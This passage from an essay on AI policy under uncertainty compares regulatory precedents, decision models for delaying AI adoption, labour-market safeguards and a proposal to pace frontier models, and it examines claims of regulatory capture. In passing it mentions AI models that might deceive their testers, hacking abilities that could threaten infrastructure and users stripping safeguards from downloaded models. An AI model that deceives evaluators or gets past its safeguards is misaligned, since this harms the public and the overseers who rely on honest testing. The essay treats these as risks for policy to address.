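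Forecast accuracy explains little of the difference. The ozone treaty worked even though estimates of ozone loss varied by a factor of four or more within five years and did not predict the Antarctic hole. Song's population calculations were more precise than anything the atmospheric chemists had in 1984.

Whether a mistake could be undone matters more. If Molina and Rowland had been wrong, manufacturers would have spent money on new refrigerants but could have gone back to the old ones. The Chinese government could not give people back the children it had prevented them from having. Whether waiting is safe also depends on whether the harm can be undone. CFCs already in the air would have gone on destroying ozone for decades after governments noticed the damage, whereas China could have kept its two-child limit for another five years and tightened it later if births had risen.

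The people these policies hurt also differed greatly in their power to object. Chemical companies had lawyers, lobbyists and their own scientists, so governments heard about the weaknesses in the case against CFCs. Chinese villagers had no such influence, and their leaders could ignore evidence of the harm for decades. This kind of influence can do damage, as California's weakened bill shows, but a government misses important information about its mistakes when the people it harms cannot complain.

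Five cases are too few to establish a general law, and famous disasters and successes are no more representative than famous failed warnings. But the third premise does not always hold, because the Montreal Protocol did far more good than waiting would have done. The cases also include a strong example for the critics of what can go wrong when a government mistakes a target for a scientific finding.

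A tax on AI that replaces workers resembles both in some ways. Legislators could repeal it, and companies would pay much of the cost and complain loudly if it failed. But economists know much less about how the tax would change wages than chemists knew about chlorine and ozone. A government would have to learn the effect after adopting the tax, so regular review, which the Montreal negotiators provided for, would matter even more than it did for CFCs.

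## Whether radical uncertainty favours going ahead or holding back

When governments signed the ozone treaty in 1987, chemists understood how CFCs destroy ozone. Even if governments know much less than that about AI, and the critics are right that nobody can foresee its long-run effects, what governments should do is still unclear. People have used the same ignorance to argue both for going ahead and for holding back.

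### Cowen's argument for going ahead

In March 2023, more than three years before he signed the July statement, Tyler Cowen argued that uncertainty about AI was no reason to stop. Marginal Revolution's *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023), a post on the blog he co-writes, makes the argument in roughly five steps:

1. Nobody foresaw what printing or fossil fuels would do in the long run, and nobody can foresee what AI will do.
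2. Every specific scenario for AI, including human extinction, is therefore unlikely.
3. Americans have lived for decades in safety and without radical technological change, but this period is about to end whatever they decide.
4. AI offers immense benefits, and people who refuse it may go through the upheaval without getting them.
5. So we should "take the plunge".

Cowen accepts that the upheaval will do harm. He would still choose to have printing, which made the scientific revolution possible but also spread the writings of Lenin, Hitler and Mao. He thinks that people who argue about AI for long enough talk themselves into pessimism, because it is easier to describe how a society is destroyed than how a new one would work. But he supports research on alignment, which aims to make AI do what people intend, and has funded some of it.

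The second step does not follow from the first, because many unlikely scenarios can have the same outcome. If there are a hundred equally likely scenarios and people lose control of AI in thirty of them, each scenario has a 1% chance, but the chance of losing control is 30%.

The argument also relies on forecasts. Cowen expects AI's benefits to outweigh its harms considerably, thinks it could prolong American dominance, and sees no prospect of an international agreement to slow it down. He may be right, but he also says that nobody is good at predicting even the medium-term results of radical new technologies.

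### Alexander's reply

Scott Alexander responded within days with *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* on Astral Codex Ten. He accuses Cowen of reasoning that because we have no idea what AI will do, it will be fine. Alexander asks readers to imagine that astronomers have spotted a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth. Nobody could predict what would happen, but few people would take this as a reason not to worry.

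Alexander tries to strengthen Cowen's argument in three ways. The first is to argue that inventions have hardly ever threatened humanity, so we should assume AI won't either unless there is strong evidence that it will. But there is no base rate for alien starships, and the base rate for AI depends on whether we compare it with past inventions or with the more intelligent human species that replaced their predecessors.

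On the second reading, extinction must be unlikely because it is only one of many possible outcomes. The aliens might be scientists, missionaries or traders looking for uranium, and anyone can make an attack look as unlikely as they like by inventing more such stories. The argument works only if the stories are equally likely and equally specific, and nobody has shown that they are.

The third reading is that we should treat a danger as zero until someone proves it exists. Alexander compares this with early statements that there was no evidence the new coronavirus could spread between people. Officials also had no evidence that it couldn't, so they had to act on a best guess.

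His own best guess was a 33% chance that AI would cause human extinction, and he wanted Cowen to give a number too. He added that someone who knows nothing about a statement should give it a 50% chance. But this rule has the same weakness as the second reading, because it depends on how one divides up the possibilities. Someone who knew nothing about AI would have to give a 50% chance to each of three claims: that it will kill everyone, that it will make everyone rich, and that it will change very little. Those chances add up to 150%, which is impossible because at most one of the claims can be true. Ignorance alone therefore justifies neither a high estimate of the danger nor a low one.

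Alexander is right that uncertainty is not evidence of safety. But his reply does not refute Cowen's third step, because there is no safe default. A government that blocks AI also takes a risk, since it may lose medical treatments or leave the technology to countries that would use it worse.

Cowen imagines a reader asking whether he would board a plane with no idea whether it could land, and answers that we will have to face radical uncertainty anyway. This shows only that standing still is impossible, and governments can still go ahead later or more slowly. Even a passenger who must fly eventually would want to know whether engineers could inspect the plane first, and how long that would take.

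### The value of waiting

In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher worked out what such an inspection is worth, using the example of a natural area that a developer might destroy. Dasgupta (2017), in *Kenneth Arrow on Public Goods, Public Policy, and Environmental Economics*, gives a simple version. Suppose mining a forest would bring a net benefit *B* today. Later, people will learn whether the forest is precious. There is a probability *p* that it is, and in that case having mined it will cost them *L*. If they could restore the forest, they should mine it today whenever *B* is positive. If they can't, they should mine it today only if

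*B* > *pL* / (1 + *r*)

where *r* is the rate at which they discount the future. The right-hand side is the option value of leaving the forest alone. Only the bad case appears in it, because if the forest turns out to be ordinary, people can still mine it later.

Option value requires that the damage is irreversible and that people will learn more, but not that they dislike risk. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, independently reached a similar result, using the example of a ring road through the public forests around Paris. He proved that planners who replace uncertain benefits with their averages make irreversible decisions too often.

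Now suppose a government must decide whether to allow a new AI system. The system has a 90% chance of bringing a gain of 100 and a 10% chance of causing a loss of 1,000. Waiting a few years would reduce the gain by 20. If the government never allows the system, there is no gain or loss.

| Choice | Calculation | Average result |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy now, permanent harm | 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 1,000 | −10 |
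| Wait, learn which case holds, deploy only if beneficial | 0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 0 | 72 |
| Wait, learn nothing, deploy anyway | 0.9 × 80 − 0.1 × 1,000 | −28 |
| Deploy now, harm reversible at a loss of 50 | 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 50 | 85 |

The probabilities are the same in all four rows, so the best choice depends on whether the harm is reversible and whether the government can learn anything by waiting. If the harm is permanent and waiting would reveal it, waiting is by far the best choice. If the harm is permanent and the government would learn nothing by waiting, it should never deploy the system. If it can reverse the harm cheaply, it should deploy at once.

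These conditions need not hold perfectly. If a period of testing would catch a harmful system with probability *c* and never reject a beneficial one, waiting is worth 100*c* − 28, so it is better than a permanent ban if the tests catch more than 28% of harmful systems. With perfect tests, waiting is better than deploying now unless reversing the harm would cost less than 180.

The government doesn't need an exact probability of harm either. If the harm is permanent and the tests are perfect, waiting is better whenever the chance of harm is above about 2%. But it still has to forecast whether the harm would be permanent and whether waiting would reveal it.

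Waiting can also do irreversible damage. In environmental policy, people can't recover the money they spend on precautions, and Sims and Finnoff (2016) note in *Opposing Irreversibilities and Tipping Point Uncertainty* that this often matters more than the irreversibility of the environmental damage. If AI is delayed, patients may die before a treatment arrives, and a country whose AI companies move abroad may never get them back. This is Cowen's point, put in economic terms, that there is no safe default.

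The prospect of learning more does not always favour caution. Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) found that expected scientific progress justifies earlier prevention only under restrictive conditions. People who will know more later can also respond better then, so it may be reasonable to take more risk today.

### Learning by waiting

Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman (2024) applied this reasoning to AI in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*. They model an economy in which each industry can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may cause a disaster, such as mass unemployment or disinformation that damages democracy. If it does, some industries that have switched cannot go back, and the damage grows with the technology's capabilities.

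People in the model learn simply by waiting. Let μ₀ be the initial probability that the technology will cause a disaster at some point. If it will, the disaster has a constant chance λ of arriving in any given year. After *t* years without one, the probability has fallen to

μ(*t*) = μ₀e^(−λ*t*) / (μ₀e^(−λ*t*) + 1 − μ₀)

Acemoglu and Lensman set μ₀ at 20%, twice the median estimate of existential risk in the 2022 survey of AI researchers, because they also wanted to include lesser disasters. They set λ at 5% a year. The probability of a disaster then falls to about 8% after twenty years without one and 3% after forty.

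In "Regulating Transformative Technologies", Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman find that society should adopt a new technology such as AI gradually, starting with the industries where it could do the least damage. In their numerical example, the damage in an industry ranges from one to five times its output, and half of the industries that have switched cannot go back. Full adoption should take about forty years if the new technology grows by 2.6% a year, compared with 2% for the old one, and almost sixty years if it grows by 3.8%.

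There are two reasons to adopt a better technology more slowly. A more capable technology does more damage if it goes wrong, and with faster growth, more of its value lies in the distant future, so a delay of a few years loses relatively little of that value. This result applies mainly to the dangerous industries. Where the damage would be smaller than the industry's output, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner. Solving the model's adoption condition with these numbers shows that the safest industries should switch after about 9 years if growth is fast and 18 if it is slow.

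Private firms in the model adopt the technology too early because they bear only part of the damage, which gives governments a reason to slow them down. But the forty and sixty years are not a timetable for AI. Acemoglu and Lensman stress that the model's inputs are extremely uncertain, so even this argument for caution depends on forecasts.

Their model also excludes any technology that grows faster than the rate at which people discount the future, which is 4% in the example. The AI professionals whom Karger and colleagues surveyed expected growth of 5.3% if AI progress is rapid. The chance of disaster in the model also stays constant as the technology improves, so a decade without disaster is equally reassuring whether AI is weak or strong, which is much the same reasoning that Alexander's patient used to keep raising the dose.

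### Learning through use

Joshua Gans questions whether waiting teaches people anything. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls learning without adoption "lab learning" and contrasts it with harms that people discover only by using AI. In his model, AI brings a benefit *b* in each of two periods. There is a probability μ that it also does damage *d*, which is larger than *b*. Full adoption in the first period reveals whether AI is harmful, and if people can then drop it, adopting it is worth

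*b* − μ*d* + δ(1 − μ)*b*

where δ is the weight on the second period.

Suppose the benefit is 10, the damage is 30, the chance of damage is 40% and δ is 0.9. Using AI in the first period then loses 2 on average. But there is a 60% chance that AI proves harmless and people can use it again in the second period, which adds 5.4 on average. Trying AI is therefore worth 3.4, although nobody would adopt it if they had to decide once and for all.

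Gans compares how fast people should adopt AI in the first period with how fast they should adopt it if they could learn nothing. An optimist here would adopt AI even without learning more, and a pessimist would not.

| How people learn | Adoption is reversible | Adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| Through use | Faster | Slower for optimists, often faster for pessimists |
| In the lab | No change | Slower for optimists, no change for pessimists |

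Acemoglu and Lensman's advice to delay belongs in the bottom right cell. They acknowledge that early adoption might help people learn, but leave that possibility for future work.

Which row applies depends on the harm. Regulators can test drugs and building materials before people use them, and companies can test whether a model helps with hacking before they release it. Harms that depend on how millions of people react are much harder to test for. Gans gives the example of students, who may lose motivation if AI can do their assignments but may also gain a personal tutor. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence* adds misinformation and the replacement of workers. Laboratory tests could not have shown that cash machines would lead banks to open more branches.

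Gans's reply is therefore strongest on the effects that economists who favour steering care about most. But in his model, full adoption reveals the harm within one period, and real harms can take much longer to appear. American teller numbers held up for decades after cash machines arrived, and leaded petrol poisoned children for decades before governments banned it. People learn about a harm from using a technology only if someone measures it, and a slow-building harm may be widespread before anyone does.

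Some harms need both wide use and time to appear. If AI does the simple work that junior lawyers used to learn from, a firm may notice nothing until it runs short of experienced lawyers ten years later. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) model a society that learns about a technology both by using it and as time passes. They find that the best protection against the worst case is a limit on how fast the technology can expand, which regulators adjust as they learn more.

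In his Project Syndicate article *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, Gans calls for small-scale experiments with AI and ways to make its adoption easier to reverse, rather than unrestricted use. A country can also learn from those that adopt AI first. This can help it avoid harms that stay within the adopting countries, such as damage to their schools, but not a catastrophe that crosses borders.

### The Collingridge dilemma

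David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, explained in 1980 why it is so hard to choose when to act. As Edge's *The Collingridge Dilemma* quotes him, "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time people see the need, change has become expensive and slow. *Social Control of Technological Risks* attributes this partly to the people and companies that have come to depend on the technology and want to keep it. Many parents and doctors now worry about social media's effect on children, for example, but Gans points out that social media is so widespread that no simple regulation would solve the problem.

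To add the dilemma to the example of the AI system, suppose reversing the harm costs 50 at first, and this cost doubles every year as people come to rely on the system. If the harm appears after one year, reversing it costs 100, and deploying now is worth 80 on average, which is still better than the 72 from waiting. If the harm takes three years to appear, reversing it costs 400, and deploying now is worth only 50. So the government needs to know whether it will discover the harm before people's reliance on the system makes it too expensive to reverse.

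Rapid AI progress can make dependence on AI grow faster. If the cost of reversal doubled every six months, even a harm that appeared after one year would cost 200 to reverse, and waiting would be better. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months after its release. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) cites research showing that many risks of generative AI became apparent only after companies had deployed it widely.

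Detection of harm to workers has not kept pace. Four years after ChatGPT came out, economists still cannot say how much of the shortfall in office jobs is due to AI. By the time they can, employers may be using quite different systems. Collingridge described an early period when people do not know a technology's effects, followed by a later one when the technology is hard to change, but AI may become hard to change before people know its effects.

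Governments may have very little time to act on the most dangerous systems. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) lists fifteen developments that could leave them unable to restrain AI. Barnett is a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that AI could cause human extinction. Four of the developments are reversible in Barnett's view, six are difficult to reverse and five are almost impossible to reverse. The difficult ones include the spread of AI chips and society's dependence on AI. The almost impossible ones include the release of a dangerous model, because the leading open models take up only about a terabyte and anyone can copy them.

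More efficient training methods are also almost impossible to reverse, since researchers cannot unlearn them. Barnett cites estimates that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If a dangerous model took 100,000 chips to train today, and governments could not detect a group of 100 chips, they would have a little over six years at the slower rate, or less than two at the faster rate, before someone could train the model in secret. Barnett thinks governments might not recognise the point of no return when they reach it, so he wants them to prepare early, while preparation is still fairly cheap.

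The option-value argument for holding back is convincing for models that could cause a catastrophe, because the harm would be permanent and companies can discover some dangerous abilities through testing. It is much weaker for office software that might lower wages, because a government could still tax or restrict such software years later, although this would not restore the years of work that some people had already lost.

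Collingridge thought people could do more to keep technologies easy to change than to overcome their ignorance of the effects. In *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, Genus and Stirling list some of his suggestions, which include keeping several technologies available, choosing ones that tolerate mistakes, and preferring many small units to a few large ones. For example, a hospital that keeps enough radiologists to read its scans without AI can drop a faulty system within days, but it has to pay their salaries every year and may never need the extra staff. A hospital that has dismissed its radiologists saves that money but may need years to replace them.

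## Institutions that depend less on foresight

A government can prepare for its own mistakes, as a hospital does when it pays for spare radiologists so that it can reverse a decision. Governments can insure people against losing work whatever the cause, decide in advance what to do if conditions worsen, collect evidence for later decisions, and set dates for reconsidering a rule. These measures don't require a forecast of wages in 2050, but each still needs some foresight.

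### Insurance against losing work

Unemployment insurance pays people who lose their jobs, whether the cause is AI, a recession or a trade war, so the government does not need to know which technologies will replace workers. But it does need to foresee who will need help and for how long. American states generally pay only people who have lost a job and had earned enough beforehand, so a graduate who never gets a first job receives nothing, even though the recent shortfall in office jobs comes mostly from employers not hiring. Benefits also usually stop after 26 weeks or less, which is too short for someone whose occupation has disappeared.

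In Noahpinion, Noah Smith proposes near-universal cash benefits, which would reach the graduate. He wants to introduce them before any crisis, because enlarging an existing programme is easier than building one in an emergency. Experience from the pandemic supports his argument. In spring 2020 the American tax authority paid tens of millions of people within about three weeks of Congress approving the money, because it already had their bank details. Many state unemployment offices had computers too old to calculate a share of each person's former pay, so Congress added a flat $600 a week for everyone. The economists Peter Ganong, Pascal Noel and Joseph Vavra calculated that about three-quarters of eligible workers could then receive more than they had earned.

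The main objection is that paying every American adult $1,000 a month would cost about $3.2 trillion a year. People might also work less, though the effect seems modest. In a three-year American trial, people who received $1,000 a month worked a little over an hour a week less than people who received $50. A government could start with $100 a month, or pay nothing at first and keep an up-to-date register of bank accounts. Sarma and colleagues warn that larger benefits and retraining programmes take years of legislative and administrative work to prepare, so a government that waits for mass displacement will leave workers unprotected when they most need help.

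Smith would also make the tax on profits rise automatically when labour's share of national income falls too low, and spend the proceeds on cash benefits. He gives no figures. If, for example, the federal rate, now 21%, rose by one point for every point that labour's share fell below 55%, it would be 23.3% at the latest share of 52.7%. Each extra point of tax would raise roughly $25 billion a year, but a one-point fall in labour's share costs workers well over $200 billion a year. The rate would have to rise much more steeply to replace most of that loss.

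This tax avoids the problem of Smith's planner in 1870, because nobody has to sort inventions into good and bad. If AI turns out to help workers, the rate stays where it is. But the design relies on the gains from AI going to profits, and Smith expects some highly paid workers to gain too. If engineers' pay rises while clerks' pay falls, labour's share might not change. A government could address this by also tracking the typical worker's pay.

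Smith also proposes strengthening unions, which often hear about planned automation long before it shows up in national statistics. American dockworkers' unions oppose automated ports, so stronger unions might block useful technology. Smith replies that unions accept automation when they have a long-term stake in the business. Unions in Rotterdam reluctantly accepted it after agreeing on arrangements to keep dockworkers employed, and in Germany, where unions have seats on company boards, they tend to support it.

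### Trigger rules

A trigger rule is a policy fixed in advance that takes effect when a measured indicator crosses a stated level. Legislators can agree on the response before an emergency without predicting when it will come. They still have to choose the right indicator, level and response.

The United States has used trigger rules for unemployment benefits since 1970. When unemployment in a state is high and rising, the Extended Benefits programme adds 13 weeks of payments, or 20 in the worst conditions. Under one trigger that states can choose to adopt, the state's unemployment rate must average at least 6.5% over three months and be at least 1.1 times its level in the same months of either of the two previous years.

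The programme has paid benefits in several recessions, but Congress still passed temporary extensions in 1991, 2002, 2008 and 2020, which suggests that the triggers were too weak. A particular weakness is the requirement that unemployment be rising. If a state's rate rises to 10% and stays there for three years, it is no longer higher than in either of the two previous years, so the extra payments stop even though unemployment has not fallen. Congress addressed this in December 2010, after the financial crisis, by temporarily letting states compare their rates with those of three years earlier.

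A trigger can also give a false alarm. In 2019 the economist Claudia Sahm proposed sending people money when the three-month average of the national unemployment rate rises half a percentage point above its low of the previous year. This rule would have identified every American recession since 1970 early. In July 2024 unemployment crossed the threshold, partly because immigration had enlarged the labour force, but no recession followed.

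None of these rules would respond to the decline in office jobs, because overall unemployment is low. The share of people aged 25 to 54 who have jobs would be a better indicator, since it falls when people stop looking for work and is little affected by retirement. It would not show whether AI caused a decline. That doesn't matter for cash benefits, but a tax on automation tied to this share alone could rise in an ordinary recession.

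Slow and inaccurate data are a harder problem. In September 2025 the Bureau of Labor Statistics estimated that the United States had 911,000 fewer jobs that March than the bureau's monthly figures showed. A trigger based on the monthly figures might have stayed off for a year when it should have been on. Legislators can make up for the delay by setting the trigger at a lower level, but this causes more false alarms. For cash payments, the extra false alarms are often worth accepting, since the government can stop the payments when the data improve.

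Sarma and colleagues are more sceptical of automatic responses to what AI can do. AI has passed professional examinations and beaten benchmarks that were meant to last for years, but policy hardly changed in response to any one of these. They think nobody can specify the important thresholds well in advance, and that the right response depends on circumstances nobody has foreseen. They prefer triggers that make officials reassess their plans.

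### Measurement and disclosure

John Cochrane used aviation as his example of repairing damage as it appears. Flying became safe partly because people learned from accidents, which they could do because governments require airliners to carry flight recorders and because American crash investigators work for a different agency from the one that regulates airlines. Repairing the damage from AI would also require someone to record what went wrong.

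Anthropic followed this reasoning when it supported disclosure laws such as California's SB 53. Amodei recalls in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that in 2023 and 2024 the company expected AI to become dangerous but did not know in what form. Detailed rules might have imposed pointless duties and missed the real risks, so the company first sought to gather evidence through disclosure.

By June 2026 Dario Amodei thought it was time for binding rules. His main example was Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose hacking ability could threaten banks and other critical infrastructure. The example is better evidence for testing models than for disclosure laws, since the ability was discovered in Anthropic's own model. He also worried that governments' first actions were at least a year behind AI's progress.

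He wants governments to expand their statistics on how AI affects jobs. Anthropic publishes an index of how people use its models, but governments have data that companies lack, such as tax records of who works where and for how much. Statisticians must decide what to record before the change happens. If nobody asked employers in 2023 what tasks their junior staff did, researchers in 2030 cannot reliably find out which of those tasks AI took over. Sarma and colleagues add that annual assessments will be too slow if AI transforms the economy in the late 2020s, and want officials to follow several indicators in real time.

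Governments can also use research as an excuse for delay, as the American government did with leaded petrol. One remedy is to decide in advance when officials must either act on the evidence or explain publicly why they won't.

### Expiry dates and scheduled review

Lawrence McCray, Kenneth Oye and Arthur Petersen looked for rules of this kind in American environmental, health and safety regulation. In a 2010 article they defined planned adaptation as committing to revise a rule as knowledge improves and working to produce that knowledge. They found only a handful of programmes that did both. Agencies usually revise rules after a disaster or a lawsuit, if they revise them at all.

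One of their examples is the limit on fine particles in the air. The law requires the Environmental Protection Agency to review it every five years, and the government has funded a large research programme on the particles' health effects. After setting the first limit in 1997, the agency completed reviews in 2006, 2012 and 2020, so each took between six and nine years. Although the reviews were late, the 2012 one led the agency to cut the permitted annual average from 15 to 12 micrograms per cubic metre.

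An expiry date puts more pressure on legislators, because the rule lapses unless they renew it, but it does not guarantee that they will look at the evidence. In 2001 Congress put expiry dates on 16 surveillance powers in the Patriot Act, and in 2006 it made 14 of them permanent. Wage insurance for American workers displaced by trade stopped accepting new groups of workers in July 2022, because Congress had let the wider programme lapse, and the full study showing how well the insurance had worked did not come out until 2024.

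Legislators therefore have to judge whether it would be worse to keep a bad rule too long or to let a good one lapse. An expiry date suits a rule that does a lot of harm if it stays in force too long, such as China's one-child limit. A scheduled review that keeps the rule in force meanwhile suits protection of the ozone layer, where a lapse could do damage that takes decades to repair. Businesses object that either arrangement makes it hard to plan, and each expiry or review gives lobbyists another chance to weaken the rule. With a fixed timetable, businesses at least know when the rule might change, and a published assessment makes it easier to see when legislators have ignored the evidence.

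### Robust decision making

A government can combine these designs in many ways, and under deep uncertainty it has no agreed probabilities with which to compare them. Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of RAND addressed this problem in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003). The method that they and their colleagues developed, called robust decision making, looks for policies that do reasonably well in many different futures:

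1. Planners list the policies they could adopt, the results they care about and the things they cannot predict.
2. They use a computer model to estimate how each policy would perform in hundreds or thousands of futures, without deciding how likely each one is.
3. They look for the conditions under which a promising policy fails.
4. They change the policy to cope with those conditions, often by adding a trigger, and test it again.
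5. They show officials what the remaining policies would cost in good futures and save in bad ones.

Planners often compare policies by their regret, which is how much worse a policy does in a given future than the best available policy would have done. The following table gives invented scores for how well a country does, with the regret in brackets:

| Policy | AI changes little | Jobs disappear gradually | Jobs disappear suddenly | Largest regret |
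|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave AI alone | 100 (0) | 70 (20) | 10 (30) | 30 |
| Tax automation now | 70 (30) | 85 (5) | 40 (0) | 30 |
| Insurance with triggers | 95 (5) | 90 (0) | 30 (10) | 10 |

Insurance with triggers is the best policy in only one of the three futures, but it is close to the best in the other two. With these scores, leaving AI alone does better than the insurance on average only if the chance that AI will change little is above 80%. The tax can do better than the insurance only if the chance of sudden job losses is above one-third. People who disagree a good deal about the odds could therefore still agree on the insurance.

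But the result depends on the scores. If the triggers acted so late that the insurance scored only 5 in the sudden case, its regret there would be 35, the largest in the table. The planners should then speed up the triggers before trying to improve their forecasts of AI.

RAND researchers applied the method to the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, which manages water for a fast-growing area east of Los Angeles. They tested the agency's 2005 plan in 200 simulated futures, and the plan's costs rose above an acceptable level in 120 of them. Most of the failures combined three conditions: less rain, larger losses of imported water to climate change, and less rainwater soaking into the ground. The researchers then tested plans that had the agency monitor its water supplies and add measures such as conservation and recycling when supplies ran low, and these plans failed much less often.

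The method found a weakness in a real plan. But the planners had good models of how rain becomes groundwater, and economists have no equally reliable models of how AI changes wages. Simulating many futures is of little use if they all contain the same mistake about how employers respond.

### RAND's principles for AI

Sarma and colleagues end their discussion of strategy with four principles for acting under uncertainty about AI:

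1. Take the shift towards earlier forecasts of human-level AI seriously, without treating its early arrival as certain.
2. Accept that experts may go on disagreeing until events settle the matter, so do not wait for consensus.
3. Give priority to investments that are useful in many futures, such as technical expertise in government and the ability to test AI systems.
4. Respond to different kinds of evidence in different fields. Security measures should follow what AI has been shown to do, support for research should continue steadily, and help for workers can follow observed changes in the economy.

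The fourth principle is the most useful, because it separates two problems that people often discuss together. A model that can help design a dangerous pathogen is a threat as soon as it exists, so officials who wait for economic data will act too late. Bookkeepers, by contrast, aren't harmed by a model that can do their work until employers use it.

The RAND researchers also suggest two events that should make officials reconsider any plan that assumes slow progress: AI completing software projects lasting several weeks on its own, and AI automating more than half of AI research. The first could come soon. If AI keeps up its recent pace on METR's measure, it will be able to handle programming tasks of eighty hours, or two working weeks, around the end of 2027. Many agencies could not finish an ordinary review by then. The second is harder to observe because AI companies hold most of the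 evidence.

### Amodei's plan to pace the frontier

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined an American law on the most advanced models. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, describes its five elements, which require very different amounts of foresight:

| Element | What it would require | What legislators must foresee |
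|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Companies assess each frontier model when they begin training it or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents | Which models will be dangerous enough to include |
| Outside testing | Agencies or licensed organisations test models, and the government can block those with unacceptable risks | Which dangers matter, and whether tests can find them |
| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders get roughly the access that employees have | Very little |
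| Speed limit | A much stronger model may not help build its successors until a waiting period is over | Whether AI will soon speed up AI research, and how long testers need |
| Pacing | The law moderates how fast AI improves across the industry | What pace is safe |

Risk assessments and embedded evaluators mainly produce information, so they would be useful under almost any forecast. Outside testing needs more foresight, because the planned tests cover biology, hacking, loss of control and other threats to national security, and might miss a danger nobody has thought of. The power to block a model covers both its training and its release. Officials can base a decision to block release on tests of the finished model, but if they block training, they are acting on a forecast of what the model would be able to do.

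The speed limit rests on an explicit forecast. Amodei says that AI cannot yet build its successors without people but could do so "in the near future", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). He recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself and may lengthen it.

The wait would do little harm if this forecast is wrong. Suppose a new model makes research *s* times as fast as it is with the older models. During a wait of *w* days, the company continues with the older ones and does work that the new model would have done in *w*/*s* days. If the next model takes longer than the wait to build, the delay is therefore

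*w*(1 − 1/*s*)

If the new model is no better at research, *s* is 1 and the wait doesn't delay the next model. If it makes research 1.5 times as fast, a 90-day wait delays the next model by 30 days, and Anthropic's 14-day wait delays it by less than five. If it makes research ten times as fast, the 90-day wait delays the next model by 81 days. The rule therefore slows companies most in the situation Amodei is worried about, and legislators don't have to predict when it will arise.

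A company might avoid the wait by building a series of models, each only slightly better than the last. The law could prevent this by comparing every model with the last one that completed the wait. Like any option to wait, the delay is worthwhile only if evaluators learn something from it. Ninety days may be enough to discover whether a model deceives its testers, but it is far too short to show how the model affects wages.

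Pacing the whole industry requires the most foresight. Officials would have to measure AI's general ability and decide how quickly it could safely rise. The computing thresholds in existing laws show how fast one such measure can go out of date. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed something similar, with shared limits on AI's intelligence relative to people's and a requirement that companies prove their safeguards work before crossing the next threshold. Companies would bear the burden of proof, but someone would still have to decide where the thresholds are and what counts as proof.

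The plan also depends on Amodei's belief that careful choices can make the risks of AI "very small". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it. If the belief is false, tests and short delays will not be enough. Amodei calls a general halt "infeasible and undesirable" (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*), partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build AI first. He expects export controls and better security to preserve the American lead during a slowdown, which is another forecast.

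### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when companies gain so much influence over their regulators that the rules serve the companies instead of the public. VandeHei and Allen quote David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, calling Amodei's plan an obvious case. Sacks argues that assessments and audits are fixed costs that large companies can absorb, but that requiring them would not work for the many small, specialised models businesses are adopting.

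The cost of compliance supports Sacks's objection if the rules cover small companies. A $10 million audit is 1% of the cost of a billion-dollar training run, but it could use up everything a start-up has raised. Amodei proposes rules for frontier models, which few start-ups can afford to train. But small models are becoming more capable, and people who download them can remove their safeguards. Exempting these models may leave dangers unregulated, while covering them would make Sacks's objection much stronger.

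Anthropic also has an obvious commercial interest. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that the company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei first called for a slowdown in September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, acknowledged that Anthropic's support for regulation had led to accusations of capture. EIG thinks capture is especially likely when regulators understand a technology less well than the companies do and when the regulators' own goals are hard to define, and both conditions fit industry-wide pacing well.

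The waiting period fits the charge less well, because the longest delay falls on the company whose new model speeds up research the most, which will often be the leader. A limit on the whole industry's pace is more suspicious, because competitors who agree to improve their products slowly can spend less on research without losing customers. Sacks made this objection in September, accusing the companies of wanting an exemption from antitrust law so that they could "form a cartel", according to Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*.

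The Federal Aviation Administration, Amodei's model for AI regulation, let Boeing employees carry out much of the safety certification of the 737 MAX, and 346 people died in two crashes in 2018 and 2019. AI testers could become similarly dependent on AI companies if the companies choose and pay them. Instead, an independent agency could assign the testers, and a levy on the whole industry could pay for the testing.

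Sacks told the companies to slow down voluntarily if they were worried, and otherwise to rely on product liability, which makes companies pay for the harm their products cause. Liability requires little foresight from legislators, because courts decide after the harm has happened. The European Union will extend product liability to software from 9 December 2026, so a software maker can be liable for a defect even if it was not careless.

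Amodei wants to keep liability and add regulation. Regulation matters most for catastrophes, because a company cannot pay more than it is worth. If a company worth $1 trillion causes $10 trillion of damage, its owners lose at most a tenth of that, so liability alone gives them too little reason to be careful. Amodei also wants to let states pass stricter laws in most areas. This would limit the damage if the companies captured federal regulators, but it would also give companies more sets of rules to follow.

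### Harm that is hidden or too fast

These institutions all work by correcting mistakes, so someone has to notice the harm in time to act. Sarma and colleagues admit that their advice to adjust economic policy gradually assumes disruption will take years. If AI automated much office work at once, workers might retrain for jobs that had also disappeared.

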